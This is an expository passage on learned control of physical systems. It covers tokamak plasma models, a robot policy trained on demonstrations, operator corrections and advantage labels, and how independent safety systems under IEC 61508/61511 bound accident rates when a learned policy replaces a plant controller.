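A model is harder to learn the further ahead it has to predict. According to *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024), small errors at each step can add up until a long prediction no longer matches the real plasma. Developers can avoid this problem where the physics is easier to compute. For example, *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a controller for the plasma's shape and position in a physics simulator.

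### Robots that practise after the demonstrations

A robot arm that drops a cup does little damage, so it can start from demonstrations and continue to learn on the job. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the company Physical Intelligence. A large network takes camera images and a written instruction, such as a request for an espresso, and outputs movements for two arms.

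The network first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the particular task. The robot then attempts the task itself. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes control remotely to correct a mistake. These corrections are a form of DAgger in which the operator chooses when to step in.

A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, counting a failure as a very long delay. Its predictions are used to work out which movements helped. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has used ten steps to get 20 closer, so those movements have an *advantage* of 10. The main network then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with an extra input stating whether each movement's advantage was above a threshold. While the robot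 is working, the software sets that input to "positive" to get the better kind of movement.

For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. At up to ten minutes per attempt, the two rounds could take up to 320 hours of robot time. Output fell after the first round, but after the second it was about twice its starting level. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. Success rates were above 90% for making espresso and for folding T-shirts and shorts, but not for folding a wider range of laundry. For espresso and the wider range of laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

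The company ran these tests itself, and human raters judged success. Making espresso for 13 hours shows that the robot can run for a long time, but factory operators also need to know how often someone had to step in. At 90% success, a person would still have to deal with one box in ten. People also labelled the attempts and reset the scene between them.

The corrections helped less than one might expect. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised output by 50% without any corrections. Amin and colleagues explain that operators can rescue a robot from a large mistake, but their corrections interrupt its work, vary in quality and can't easily teach it to move faster. Even so, training labels every correction as a good movement, whatever the second network predicts. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots for shops, keeps this rule.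 The rule makes sense when the operator is skilled, but it also trains the robot to copy clumsy corrections.

Billard and colleagues recommend combining learning with knowledge of physics and with control methods whose behaviour engineers can prove, rather than having robots learn everything from data.

### What a separate safety system can guarantee

Process plants already have a separate safety system that protects them from their ordinary controllers. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. If pressure in a boiler passes a set point, the safety system cuts the fuel, whatever the controller is doing. Engineers can replace the controller with a learned policy without changing the safety system, so they don't have to prove anything about a neural network to know that the fuel will probably stop.

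IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, set out how reliable this protection must be. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how often each would arise and choose a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 2 function that acts only occasionally must fail in fewer than one in 100 of the cases where the plant needs it. The accident rate is then roughly

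$$\text{accidents per year} = \text{demands per year} \times \text{chance of failure per demand}$$

If the old controller lets the pressure reach the set point once in ten years, and the safety function fails one time in 100, the plant will have an accident every 1,000 years on average. A learned policy that saves fuel by running closer to the limit might reach the set point once a year. With the same safety system, the average interval between accidents would then fall to 100 years. The plant's hazard analysis would need revising before the policy took over.

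Field tests are usually too short to measure how often a policy violates its operating limits. The data-centre policy ran for 2,000 hours without exceeding its temperature limit. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, that record would still be compatible with about 13 violations a year.

Cutting the fuel makes a boiler safe, but a server room needs a fallback controller that keeps the fans running. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the building's management system checked each command, could change it before it reached the equipment, and could return control to the old rules. The policy had to obey 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. Managers found it hard to list all the limits in advance, and some combinations of limits left no permitted setting. Learning limits from operators' behaviour might help managers write such a list, but it can't replace a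 hazard analysis.

A safety function covers only the hazards that someone identified. It may also fail together with the policy if both depend on the same drifting sensor, so engineers keep the two systems independent. Robots have their own safety standards, and a limit on an arm's speed and force protects people nearby but doesn't stop the arm from spilling coffee. A pressure switch won't detect that a policy is wearing out a pump by changing its speed every few minutes. Maintenance staff would have to look for that kind of damage, and it might take months to appear, so a two-week test could miss it.
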